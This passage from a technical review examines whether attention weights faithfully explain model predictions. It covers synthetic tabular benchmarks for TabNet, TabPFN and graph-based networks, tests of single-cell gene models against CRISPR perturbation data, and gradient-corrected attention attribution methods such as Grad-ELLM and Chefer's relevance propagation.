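On real data, nobody knows for certain which features matter, so researchers also test attention on synthetic tables. They compute the target from a few chosen columns and fill the others with noise. Then they train a model on the table and check whether the chosen columns get the largest attention weights.

However, the model may have learned something other than the rule that generated the data. It may have missed part of the rule, picked up a chance pattern in a noise column, or relied on a near-copy of a relevant column. A ranking that matched the rule would then be wrong about the model. High accuracy on new rows makes the first two problems unlikely, because a model cannot predict well without the information in the relevant columns. It does not rule out reliance on near-copies, since a model that uses them can be just as accurate.

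### TabNet's masks

Arık and Pfister tested TabNet on six artificial datasets with 10,000 training rows each. In Syn2, the target depends only on columns X3 to X6. In Syn4, the value of column X11 determines whether the target depends on X1 and X2 or on X3 to X6.

For Syn2, TabNet's combined masks were almost zero on the irrelevant columns. For Syn4, it used one mask for the switch and gave almost no weight to columns outside the two groups. Finding the switch is a success because a score based only on a column's own contribution can miss a switch completely, as in the example by Amekoe and colleagues.

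TabNet's accuracy suggests that it ignored the noise. The table gives the AUROC on new rows for TabNet and two other networks, one that used every column and one that used only the columns relevant to at least some rows.

| Dataset | All columns | Relevant columns only | TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syn2 | 0.789 | 0.873 | 0.892 |
| Syn4 | 0.558 | 0.774 | 0.776 |

Noise columns clearly hurt the network that used everything. TabNet would hardly have matched the restricted network if it had relied on them much.

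The masks are weaker evidence than they look. Arık and Pfister show them only as pictures and don't report how much weight fell on irrelevant columns. In a footnote, they say they trained the pictured models on 10 million rows instead of 10,000 because this gave sharper masks. Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *InterpreTabNet*, generated data in the same way and found that TabNet put less weight on X3 to X6 than their own variant did. Their comparison is also visual, and it favors their own model. But they saw similar blurring on real census data, where TabNet's masks overlapped from step to step and together covered every feature, even with only two steps.

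Arık and Pfister also tested TabNet on a real dataset where it is partly known which features matter. The task is to predict whether a mushroom is edible, and a model given only the mushroom's odor can exceed 98.5% accuracy. TabNet reached 100% and gave odor 43% of the total importance, while LIME, integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLift, gave it less than 30% in an earlier paper. Arık and Pfister count the higher share in TabNet's favor. Odor probably should rank first, but its correct share is unknown, since other columns may carry some of the same information and a model can use them.

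On the census data, where the task is to predict income, TabNet, SHAP and two other methods all ranked age first but differed on the features below it. SHAP ranked marital status second, while TabNet ranked it ninth, and the Spearman correlation between these two rankings is 0.64.

### sTabNet's removal test

In *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024) tested sTabNet, a sparse network with an attention layer on its input columns. Their artificial tables had 1,000 rows and 100 columns, 10 informative and 90 noise. The task was to sort rows into six classes, and a setting controlled how far apart the classes were. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a decision-tree model, and ranked features by its built-in importance score and by SHAP.

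When the classes were hard to tell apart, both XGBoost rankings poorly separated informative columns from noise. sTabNet's attention separated them more clearly, though the model needed longer training on the harder tasks. Adding noise columns lowered XGBoost's importance scores for the informative columns but did not change sTabNet's attention to them.

Raieli and colleagues conclude that attention weights discriminate better than SHAP values. But they computed the SHAP values for XGBoost, which did little better than guessing on the hardest task, so the values may have accurately described a model that had not found the informative columns. A fair comparison would require computing both attention weights and SHAP values for sTabNet.

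They also removed columns one at a time, in order of their average attention over ten models, and retrained the network on the remaining columns. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the columns with the highest weights first. Removing the columns with the lowest weights first indicated that these columns were noise.

Retraining avoids the problem that Sun raised about removal tests, since the new model is never given inputs unlike its training data. But like the logistic regression test by Škrlj and colleagues, it shows which columns are useful to a newly trained model, not which ones the original network relied on. Keeping the trained network fixed and shuffling one column at a time would have been a more informative test of the faithfulness of sTabNet's attention.

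### TabPFN with up to 512 columns

Hu and Ghelichi ran the most detailed of the favorable tests in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*. They generated two-class datasets with two informative columns and a varying number of random ones. They used a version of TabPFNv2 that gives each column its own token, in a single run without shuffling the columns. They then measured how much attention each column received from the other columns and from the label.

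Several measures summarize the result, including the average rank of the two informative columns and how often they take the top two places. The attention ratio divides the mean weight on an informative column by the mean weight on any other column. Hu and Ghelichi also measured how far the weights were from an even spread.

The two informative columns ranked highest in every case reported as the table grew from 4 to 512 columns, with 1,500 training rows throughout, and predictions stayed accurate. The ranking also held when the researchers increased the number of rows to 12,000, and when they gave 35% of the rows the wrong label.

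An appendix reports repeats of the experiment with data generated in other ways, and gives ratios for layer 12, the last layer. The first two columns of figures below come from one of these repeats. The last column is calculated from the ratio $r$ and the number of columns $n$ as $2r/(2r+n-2)$.

| Columns in the table | AUROC | Attention ratio | Share of attention on the two informative columns |
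|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.995 | 48 | 94% |
| 64 | 0.990 | 179 | 85% |
| 256 | 0.997 | 228 | 64% |
| 512 | 0.997 | 168 | 40% |

With 512 columns, each of the two informative columns gets 168 times as much attention as a typical noise column, so they still rank first. But the 510 noise columns together get about 60% of the attention. Adding up weights over groups of inputs, as Wu and colleagues did with the words in their disease forecaster, could therefore make a large group of useless columns look more important than the two decisive ones.

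Hu and Ghelichi also compared attention with SHAP. With two informative and six random columns, both methods ranked the same informative column first and the other second, and SHAP gave the random columns almost no importance. Since SHAP measures how the model's output responds to its inputs, this agreement is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with the rule. However, the comparison is based on plots, and they did not test how changing the attention weights affected the predictions.

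The attention ratio fell when some of the extra columns were related to the informative ones. Hu and Ghelichi kept the table at 512 columns and made up to 128 of them by squaring an informative column, multiplying the two informative columns together, or taking a sine or an exponential. As the number of related columns rose from 2 to 128, the ratio fell from 81 to 6, from 73 to 21 and from 151 to 11 in the three repeats, but accuracy did not decline. In some cases, an informative column dropped out of the top two.

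This is an error according to the rule that generated the labels, but it may still describe the model accurately. The exponential of a column contains nearly all the same information as the column, so TabPFN could predict from either. With eight related columns, SHAP also ranked one of the informative columns outside the top two. Attention and SHAP agreed with each other but not with the rule, as one would expect if the model had started to use the near-copies.

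### Recovering a graph of interactions

Dubbeldam, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Feature Interactions in Graph-based Tabular Deep Learning*, tested whether the attention between columns shows which columns are linked. They generated six datasets with ten variables each and picked one variable as the target. Each dataset has a known graph, in which an edge joins two variables that still depend on each other when all the others are held fixed. In a chain where $x_0$ is linked to $x_1$ and $x_1$ to $x_2$, $x_0$ and $x_2$ are correlated but have no edge between them, because $x_0$ adds no information about $x_2$ once $x_1$ is known.

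Three datasets use multivariate normal distributions (MVN), where all relationships are linear. The other three use structural causal models (SCM), in which each variable is a nonlinear function of its causes plus noise.

The researchers trained four kinds of model to predict the target. One was the FT-Transformer, and the others (FiGNN, INCE and T2G-Former) learn an explicit graph of the features. From each trained model they extracted a table of weights between variables, averaging attention maps over test rows, heads and layers. They scored it by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge has a higher weight than a randomly chosen pair without an edge. They also ran BDgraph, a statistical method that estimates the graph directly from the data. These are the scores with 4,000 training rows:

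| Dataset | FT-Transformer | FiGNN | INCE | T2G-Former | BDgraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVN 0 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| MVN 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| MVN 2 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| SCM 0 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| SCM 1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| SCM 2 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The four neural networks have average scores between 0.44 and 0.55, about the same as guessing, while BDgraph averages 0.84. Dubbeldam and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these learned interactions to explain a model. Training on up to 100,000 rows did not improve the scores, though that run covered only two of the six datasets and used default settings.

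The AUROC on individual graphs can be quite far from 0.5. On SCM 0, the FT-Transformer beat BDgraph, while on SCM 1 it did clearly worse than chance. Its scores varied little between training runs (a standard deviation of about 0.05), so its attention maps follow a stable pattern. But a stable pattern unrelated to the graph would also match some graphs by chance. For a graph with 12 edges among 45 possible pairs, chance alone gives the AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.1. Six graphs are too few to conclude much from any single score.

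FiGNN scores low partly because it has no node for the target. The researchers therefore filled in zeros for all the target's links, which puts every true edge connected to the target at the bottom of the ranking.

In a second experiment, Dubbeldam and colleagues blocked all links that were absent from the true graph. This usually improved predictions, especially with few rows. On SCM 0 with 1,000 rows, INCE's $R^2$ (the share of the target's variance that a model explains) rose from 0.617 to 0.693, and the FT-Transformer's rose from 0.685 to 0.701. With 4,000 rows, the FT-Transformer gained only 0.001. FiGNN did not benefit consistently. The researchers suspect this is because it has no target node, since T2G-Former also gained less after they removed its target node.

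Li, Al Jorf and colleagues (2026), in *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts*, obtained a similar result with TabPFNv2 without retraining it. They used a causal graph to bias the model's attention while it made predictions on data that differed from its labelled examples. This raised the AUROC by 0.011 on average. The gain grew as they revealed more of the true graph, and a random graph gave no gain.

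### Why the two kinds of result can both be right

The favorable tests check whether attention identifies the columns that matter to the target, while the test by Dubbeldam and colleagues checks whether it identifies which pairs of variables are linked. In the FT-Transformer, a feature ranking uses only the weights that the summary token, which stands for the target, gives to the columns. In a table with ten variables, these are 9 of the 90 weights in the edge test.

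A model could therefore rank features perfectly and still do poorly on edges. Suppose the graph has 12 edges, three of which connect to the target. If the target's nine weights perfectly separated its three neighbors from the rest and all the other weights were random, the expected AUROC would be at most about 0.60. Dubbeldam and colleagues do not score the target's weights separately, so their result does not show how well the FT-Transformer ranked features. *Revisiting Deep Learning Models for Tabular Data* found that the FT-Transformer's attention ranking agreed well with permutation importance on real datasets.

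A model that only has to predict the target also has little reason to learn the edges between inputs. For the MVN datasets, one can show this exactly. Let $K$ be the inverse of the covariance matrix, in which $K_{yj}$ is zero when the target $y$ and input $j$ have no edge. With all means at zero, the best prediction is:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = -\sum_{j} \frac{K_{yj}}{K_{yy}}\,x_j$$

The best predictor depends only on the entries that involve the target. The 36 entries for pairs of inputs have no effect, so two datasets with completely different edges among their inputs can have the same best predictor. This is also true of nonlinear data, because the other inputs don't improve the prediction once the model has the target's neighbors. Dubbeldam and colleagues make the general point that the training objective rewards accurate predictions but not a correct graph.

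The gains from the true graph do not show that the edges between inputs helped, because the experiment did not impose those edges separately. The true graph also identifies the target's neighbors among the inputs, and that alone is valuable when rows are scarce. Conversely, BDgraph recovered the graph fairly well on SCM 1 but predicted the target less accurately than all four neural networks, because it assumes linear relationships.

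The favorable tests could not have detected this failure because, as Dubbeldam and colleagues point out, the inputs in TabNet's synthetic datasets are independent of one another and linked only to the target. There is therefore no graph among the inputs to find. The word "interaction" adds to the confusion because it has two meanings. In Syn4, X11 interacts with X1 because it changes X1's effect on the target. For Dubbeldam and colleagues, height and weight interact if they depend on each other with everything else fixed, even if neither changes the other's effect on anything.

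The tests also used different models. Dubbeldam and colleagues left out TabPFN because its standard version puts several columns into one token. Hu and Ghelichi avoided this problem with their version, which puts one column in each token. TabPFN was also trained on huge numbers of artificial tables, many generated from causal models, so its attention may behave differently from that of a network trained on one table.

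### Whether averaging hides the edges

Dubbeldam and colleagues acknowledge that averaging attention over heads and layers might obscure a signal. They report finding no strong evidence that another method would change the conclusion, but their appendices contain results for only one method. They averaged over all of T2G-Former's layers, whereas its designers had shown its graphs for the first and last layers separately.

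Averaging heads equally is risky because they differ so much in importance, as JadAllah and colleagues found. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran TabPFN-2.5 on data with the formula $y = ab + c$ and disabled its attention heads one at a time. Two of the three heads in the first layer had equally concentrated attention. Disabling one of them changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of any other head in any layer, while disabling the other had almost no effect.

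The rescaling step could also lose information. Because a variable with many neighbors has to divide a fixed total of attention among them, Dubbeldam and colleagues set each variable's attention to itself to zero and divide the remaining weights in the row by the largest. Suppose a variable has no neighbors and correctly gives 0.98 of its attention to itself, 0.015 to a second variable and 0.005 to a third. Rescaling changes the last two weights to 1 and 0.33, so the second variable now has the highest weight that any true edge can have, although its original weight was only 0.015. It is unclear how often this happened in the six datasets, but scoring the maps with and without the rescaling would show whether it matters.

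A model can also hold information about a graph outside its attention weights. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) describes a decoder trained to reconstruct causal graphs from TabPFNv2's internal vectors, and reports that the middle layers contain most of the causal information. This makes it more likely that a model trained only to predict still encodes some information about the links between inputs, at least when it is trained on as many causal datasets as TabPFN. But the decoder had to learn how to extract the graph, and TabPFN may not use that information to make its predictions.

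## Attention between genes compared with gene perturbation experiments

Single-cell foundation models are transformers trained on measurements of gene activity in millions of individual cells. Each gene is a token, so every self-attention head produces a table of weights between genes. The two best-known models are scGPT, which combines each gene's token with its activity level, and Geneformer, which lists a cell's genes from most to least active.

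Many researchers treat these weights as evidence of gene regulation, that is, of which genes raise or lower the activity of others. Geneformer's developers write in its documentation that the model encodes "network hierarchy in the attention weights". The review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* (2026) describes both models as using attention matrices to infer regulatory relationships.

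Researchers can check such claims with CRISPR interference, which suppresses one chosen gene in living cells. They then measure which other genes change their activity. The data come from real cells, unlike the synthetic tables and graphs, and from an intervention, unlike hospital records. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, used such experiments for the most thorough test of attention between genes so far. In a post about later work, *sparse autoencoders for single cell models*, Kendiukhov argues that biology supplies "the ground truth that language lacks".

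However, perturbation experiments measure how genes act in the cell, so, as with the synthetic tables, attention could match the results even if the model's predictions did not depend on the genes with the largest weights.

### Predicting which genes respond

The main dataset covers experiments on 2,024 genes in more than 640,000 cells of K562, a human leukemia cell line. Kendiukhov ran 2,000 untreated cells through a version of Geneformer with 18 layers of 18 heads each, and averaged the attention weights over heads and cells to get one score per layer for each pair of genes. For each suppressed gene, Kendiukhov used the scores to rank 1,999 other genes by how likely they were to respond, and used the AUROC to measure how well the scores separated the genes that responded from the rest.

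Kendiukhov chose layer 13 in advance to avoid picking the best of 18 layers after seeing the results. That layer had best matched known regulation in separate data from brain tissue. Across 280 suppressed genes, the layer's attention had an average AUROC of 0.704. The correlation between two genes' activity across untreated cells, which requires no model, scored 0.703.

Both did much worse than ranking possible responders by their variance, which scored 0.881. A gene's variance is the same whichever other gene the experimenters suppress, so this method gives the same ranking for every experiment and contains no information about which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov attributes its high score to changes being easier to detect in highly variable, highly active genes, whatever the cause.

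The smaller gene set used for variance, 151 suppressed genes instead of 280, does not explain the gap. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), the preprint of the same study, reports a comparison on 269 genes in which variance scored 0.887 and the best attention layer scored 0.787.

The table adds results for RPE1, a retinal cell line. "Missed measurements" is the share of cells in which the measurement detected no activity for the gene.

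| Score | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 (layer 13) | 0.748 (layer 15) |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Average activity | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Missed measurements | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| All three gene statistics in one model | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |
| Change from adding correlation | −0.002 | −0.0006 |

### Whether attention adds to simple gene statistics

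A weak score can still be useful if it contains information that a stronger one lacks. To test whether attention does, Kendiukhov fitted a logistic regression to 559,720 pairs of a suppressed gene and a possible responder, of which 2.8% were real responses, and evaluated it on suppressed genes left out of the fitting. Adding attention to the three gene statistics made no practical difference in either cell line, as the last rows of the table show. Decision trees and stricter ways of splitting the data gave similar results in K562. The largest gain in the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.009, a relative improvement of less than 4%.

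Two further tests tried to isolate any information attention contains about pairs of genes. In the first, residualization, Kendiukhov predicted each attention score from statistics about the genes' activity, subtracted the prediction and checked whether the remainder could still identify pairs in TRRUST, a database of known regulators and their targets. In K562, attention's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.54, a loss of about three quarters of its advantage over chance, while correlation's fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. In RPE1, attention's fell from 0.722 to 0.527, while correlation's rose from 0.656 to 0.692.

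The second test, matching, compares only genes that resemble each other. For each gene that responded, Kendiukhov found five that had not responded but had similar activity, variance and missed measurements. Attention scored 0.609 on these genes in K562 and 0.568 in RPE1. Adding attention to the gene statistics again did not improve the results, so the scores are probably above 0.5 because of small differences that the matching did not remove.

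In a different control, Kendiukhov adjusted for the correlation between the two genes' activity, and attention kept 97% of its association with TRRUST. This seems to contradict the residualization result, but both results make sense if attention mostly tracks properties of individual genes, such as high activity, and not pairs whose activity rises and falls together. The claim in the preprint's title that attention captures co-expression is therefore misleading. Kendiukhov corrects it in the supplement by naming individual gene statistics as the main confounder.

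The test could also have found no added value because it is too insensitive. To rule this out, Kendiukhov simulated cells with 300 genes, including 20 regulators with known targets. Adding scores for pairs of genes then raised the AUROC by 0.452 to 0.518. But every simulated gene had the same variance, which made variance useless as a predictor. The simulation therefore shows that the test can detect a strong signal when there is little else to predict from. It is less clear whether the test would detect a weak signal when gene statistics alone already reach an AUROC of 0.895.

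Kendiukhov also tried to take the value vectors into account by scoring each pair of genes on the similarity between their output vectors from the attention heads. The best layer reached only 0.587. This is not a fair test of attention weights corrected for value vectors, because two genes can receive similar mixtures of information without either contributing to the other.

### Disabling attention heads

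To test whether particular heads were responsible for the score, Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention identified TRRUST pairs, then disabled the most "regulatory" ones and recalculated the AUROC for the 280 suppressed genes. Other runs disabled random heads, a whole layer of heads, or the feed-forward blocks that process each token after attention. The table gives the changes from the baseline of 0.704.

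| Disabled part | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 most regulatory heads | 0.0000 |
| 20 most regulatory heads | −0.0003 |
| 50 most regulatory heads | −0.0021 |
| 10 random heads | −0.0029 |
| 20 random heads | −0.0071 |
| 50 random heads | −0.0002 |
| Feed-forward block in layer 8 | −0.0053 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | 0.0000 |
| Feed-forward block in layer 15 | 0.0000 |
| Feed-forward blocks in layers 13 to 15 | 0.0000 |

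Only the drops from 10 random heads, 20 random heads and the block in layer 8 were statistically significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones and that the relevant computation is spread across the network.

The score's position in the network undermines much of this argument. The baseline of 0.704 is the score for layer 13, which the methods section lists as the primary layer. A layer computes its attention weights from the output of earlier layers, so later layers can't change layer 13's weights, and neither can its own feed-forward block, which comes after its attention. The last three rows of the table would therefore be zero in any model, whatever those parts do.

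The same problem may explain the difference between regulatory and random heads. Agreement with TRRUST is highest in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may be in layers where they cannot affect the score. Disabling the top 5 or top 10 heads from a second ranking, which favors late layers even more, did not change the score at all. Random heads are spread over the whole network, and on average about 14 of every 20 come before layer 13. A fair comparison would draw the random heads from the same layers as the regulatory ones. Oddly, disabling 20 random heads lowered the score, but disabling 50 did almost nothing.

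*Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models* (2025) describes a comparison of this kind with the opposite result. It covers scGPT and two DNA sequence models, DNABERT and Nucleotide Transformer. Heads whose attention was strongly associated with biological features mattered more for task performance than uninformative heads in the same layers.

One of Kendiukhov's own checks also suggests this. Kendiukhov measured how far the interventions shifted the model's output, to confirm that they had an effect. Replacing the attention of ten regulatory heads with equal weights shifted the output about 23 times as much as doing so for ten random heads. This measurement is arguably more relevant to faithfulness because it concerns what the model computes rather than how well one layer's weights match an experiment. However, late heads may have a larger effect simply because they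 are closer to the output.

The scGPT results are more informative than the Geneformer results because disabling heads did change the score, which here measured agreement with TRRUST. Disabling the 20 most regulatory of scGPT's 96 heads lowered the AUROC by 0.039 in immune cells, 0.046 in kidney and 0.101 in brain. Disabling 20 random heads lowered it by an average of 0.063, 0.077 and 0.067, respectively, with standard deviations of 0.041 to 0.054. The regulatory heads in scGPT therefore had no clear special role in producing attention that agrees with TRRUST.

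### What attention does contain

Attention between genes is far from random. The next table gives the AUROC of Geneformer's attention in K562 cells for known protein interactions from the STRING database and known regulatory relationships from TRRUST.

| Layer | Protein interactions | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.558 |
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.691 |
| 4 | 0.546 | 0.686 |
| 8 | 0.530 | 0.631 |
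| 13 | 0.574 | 0.708 |
| 15 | 0.525 | 0.750 |
| 17 | 0.485 | 0.664 |
| Correlation, for comparison | 0.562 | 0.649 |

Kendiukhov describes this as protein interactions in early layers and regulation in late ones. The evidence for protein interactions depends heavily on layer 0, since layer 1 is barely above chance. The evidence for regulation is stronger. Layer 15 beats correlation by 0.10, though only 175 TRRUST pairs were available for the comparison. Layer 13 also scored above chance for each of nine regulators with at least four known targets, averaging 0.654.

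Averaging over layers can hide this information, as it did in the tabular models. In the brain data, attention pooled over all of Geneformer's layers had an AUROC of 0.543 for TRRUST pairs, while layer 13 alone reached 0.694.

In RPE1 cells, attention also predicted the effects of suppressing genes better than correlation did, scoring 0.748 against 0.658 over 1,251 suppressed genes. This advantage varies a lot with the setup. It was 0.090 in layer 15 but only 0.036 in layer 13, the layer chosen in advance. On a subset of 418 suppressed genes, attention scored 0.024 lower than correlation when the ranking covered about 3,300 genes and 0.168 higher when it covered the 2,000 most variable ones. In K562 experiments that activated genes instead of suppressing them, attention scored 0.55 and correlation 0.65. In RPE1, as in K562, each gene's variance predicted the effects better than either, so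 attention may have done better than correlation in RPE1 because it tracks responsive genes more closely.

Kendiukhov suggests that mixing different kinds of cells weakens the signal, and proposes grouping similar cells before scoring pairs of genes. Kendiukhov reports that this method improved the recovery of known regulation in brain data by a factor of up to 1.85, but the preprint's supplement lists that factor in a table of simulated cells. With real Geneformer attention, the largest improvement was 0.060 in AUROC, in layer 8, and layer 13 did not improve.

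Kalfon, Samaran and colleagues (2025), in *scPRINT*, are more optimistic about attention. They trained the scPRINT model on 50 million cells specifically to extract gene networks from its attention heads. For 26 cell types from kidney, retina and colon, they compared these networks with Omnipath, a collection of about 90,000 curated connections, and with other biological evidence. They report that scPRINT outperformed scGPT, Geneformer and two methods that do not use attention on most of their benchmarks.

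They either averaged all the heads or selected heads that matched part of a known network. To select heads, they used half of the Omnipath connections and one cell type per dataset, then applied the same heads to the other cell types. Selection is a sensible way to handle uninformative heads, but it needs a partly known network.

Some of the agreement may come from sources other than the cells being analyzed. scPRINT represents each gene by an embedding of its protein sequence, which contains some information about protein interactions. On simulated cells, scPRINT was the only method to recover meaningful connections, and Kalfon and colleagues suggest that it may have learned common connections of the simulated network during training. Outperforming other network methods also doesn't show whether attention adds anything to simple gene statistics, a test that Geneformer failed.

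### Limits of the reference data

Databases such as TRRUST list only a fraction of real regulatory relationships, so a true but undiscovered pair counts as an error when attention ranks it highly. The listed relationships also may not hold in the tissue under study. In one comparison on brain cells, attention had an AUROC of 0.524 for recovering known regulatory relationships. GENIE3 and GRNBoost2, two algorithms for inferring gene networks, scored 0.523 and 0.526. All three scores are close to chance (0.5), possibly because of problems with the reference database.

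An incomplete database can also inflate a method's score. Some regulators have many listed targets, so a method can score well by giving those regulators high weights for every gene, without identifying which genes they regulate. Kendiukhov tested this by randomly rewiring the TRRUST network while keeping each gene's number of connections. Attention in K562 still scored 0.63 on the rewired networks, so a large part of its apparent success came from how many connections each gene has.

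Perturbation experiments avoid these problems, but they measure the overall effects of suppressing a gene, which can differ from its direct regulation of other genes. If gene A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A can change C even though A does not regulate C directly. Or A may directly regulate a gene whose activity hardly changes when A is suppressed, because other regulators compensate. Even a perfect map of direct regulation would therefore not fully predict the experimental results. Kendiukhov makes this distinction and concludes that attention may still help to suggest regulatory pairs for laboratory tests, but that researchers should not use it to predict the effects of suppressing a gene. The second conclusion has much better support than the first, given how much of the TRRUST signal disappeared after residualization.

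Models with poor attention scores may still have learned something about regulation. *Residual-stream geometry of single-cell foundation models carries incremental gene-regulatory signal across tissues* (2026) examines the vectors that these models pass from layer to layer. Adding a score based on the geometry of those vectors to standard network inference raised the AUROC by 0.023 to 0.085. The baseline combined co-expression and tree-based importance scores, so the gain is not directly comparable with Kendiukhov's result.

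### Measuring what the model used

The gene suppression experiments test whether attention reflects biology. Other studies of gene and protein models compare attention with measures of what the model's output depends on, or use those measures instead.

*Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules* (2026) reports that in a graph-based model of gene activity in blood, genes with high attention tended to rank low on measures of how much the predictions depended on them, with correlations as low as −0.57. Several of the high-attention genes were broadly correlated with markers of unrelated blood cell types. The paper suggests that attention may have reflected a dominant technical or structural pattern in the samples. The dataset was modest in size, so other data may not show such strong negative correlations.

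For proteins, the features are amino acids. *Insights Into the Inner Workings of Transformer Models for Protein Function Prediction* (Wenzel, Grüner and Strodthoff, 2024) applies integrated gradients to the output of each of a model's 480 attention heads instead of reading the heads' attention weights. For some heads, relevance was high in regions that biologists had annotated as functionally important. At the model's input, relevance for the label "membrane" matched the parts of proteins that cross the cell membrane, but relevance for "catalytic activity" and "binding" did not match the corresponding annotations. In a separate enzyme classification task, relevance matched active sites and binding sites for five of six classes. These results support the view that attention heads are useful components of the model, but they do not support using attention weights to rank amino acids.

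In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) object that attention is "output-agnostic". A model that predicts the activity of many genes uses the same attention weights for all of them, so the weights cannot show that gene A matters for predicting B but not C. The researchers instead use layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from one chosen output and traces it back through the network to give every input a signed score. When models classified cell types, these scores identified known marker genes far better than the genes' activity levels did.

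Regulation was harder to recover. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues simulated a network of 128 genes and trained a model that combines scGPT with a second network to predict the effect of perturbing each gene. The model captured the main direction of the responses, but its average error across all genes was 0.855, compared with 0.606 for a simple baseline that predicts the mean of the perturbed cells. Relevance traced from gene to gene identified direct targets slightly better in the true network than in rewired ones, but it did not recover whether the effect was positive or negative.

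They then simulated a more realistic case in which researchers know only which of the six most responsive genes are direct targets. The relevance scores easily outperformed randomly chosen targets. But the scores did no better than chance against rewired networks that preserved each gene's number of connections, because they identified responsive genes in general without separating the direct targets from the other responsive genes.

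## Corrected attention scores and models built to be faithful

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced attention weights with relevance traced back from the output. Other researchers keep the weights and try to correct them, either by adding terms the weights leave out or by learning from experiments how to combine them. Some change the model or its training so that its explanations are more likely to be right.

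### Adding value vectors and gradients

An attention weight $a_i$ does not account for the value vector $v_i$ that it multiplies. The simplest correction is to multiply the weight by the vector's length, giving $a_i\lVert v_i\rVert$, which lowers the rank of an input with a large weight but a value vector close to zero. However, this score ignores the vector's direction, so a word that counts strongly against the prediction scores as high as one that counts equally strongly for it.

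Multiplying the weight by a gradient adds the direction:

$$a_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i}$$

In a single attention layer, this is the weight times the input's contribution, $a_i s_i$, which Serrano and Smith tested in small text classifiers. A transformer has one such product for every pair of tokens in every head and layer. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, average them over $L$ layers with $H$ heads each:

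$$M = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{lh}\odot \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{lh}}\right)$$

Here $A^{lh}$ is the table of attention weights in one head, and $y$ is the model's score for the chosen class. Setting negative gradients to zero keeps only the weights whose increase would raise that score.

To test the scores, they fine-tuned BERT on three text datasets and masked the top 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens in each ranking. They then measured the average fall in the output for the class, where a larger fall indicates a better ranking.

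| Score | Film sentences | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, all positions | 0.072 | 0.046 | 0.030 |
| Raw attention, summary token only | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| Attention × gradient, all positions | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| Attention × gradient, summary token only | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.156 |

Using only the summary token's attention improved the results about as much as adding gradients did. Together, the two changes raised the score three- to fivefold, to roughly the level of SHAP, and required only one forward and one backward pass.

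Eggen and colleagues' best score ranks tokens by attention times gradient. They present it as a Shapley value, but the payoff in their game is a plain sum over tokens, so each token's Shapley value is just its own entry in $M$, up to a constant factor, as they acknowledge. For sentences of at most 15 tokens, they could compute exact Shapley values from the model's own predictions. On those sentences, the exact values scored 0.301 and attention times gradient scored 0.209, so attention times gradient still missed much of the words' influence.

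Grad-ELLM applies a similar correction to language models that write one token at a time. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compute the gradient $g$ of the next token's score with respect to an attention layer's output, and score input *i* by:

$$\max(0,\ \lambda_i\, g \cdot v_i)$$

They then combine the scores across layers. The factor $\lambda_i$ is the similarity between query and key, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They use this instead of the softmax weight because softmax weights often concentrate on very few tokens.

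Grad-ELLM was tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The test blanked out words at random, with higher-scoring words more likely to be removed, and kept the expected amount of removed text equal across methods. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but its gains over raw attention were uneven: 0.919 against 0.768 on one model and 0.520 against 0.507 on the other. Random scores got 0.779 and 0.499, respectively. The larger gain came entirely from one dataset of yes-or-no questions; on the other four datasets, raw attention averaged 0.567 and Grad-ELLM 0.550. When the test kept the high-scoring words instead of removing them, raw attention did slightly better on both models.

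### Passing relevance through all the layers

These scores add up or average the layers without following how information moves from one to the next. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, introduced a method that does follow it, and much later work starts from theirs. It has four steps:

1. Start with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and share it out backward through the network, with a correction that keeps the total constant.
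2. For each attention weight, multiply the relevance $R$ that reaches it by its gradient.
3. Drop the negative products, average over heads, and add the identity matrix $I$ to account for the skip connection around the layer.
4. Multiply the resulting matrices for all the layers and read the summary token's row.

For layer *b*, the matrix is:

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \mathrm{mean}_h\!\left[\max\!\left(0,\ \nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)\right]$$

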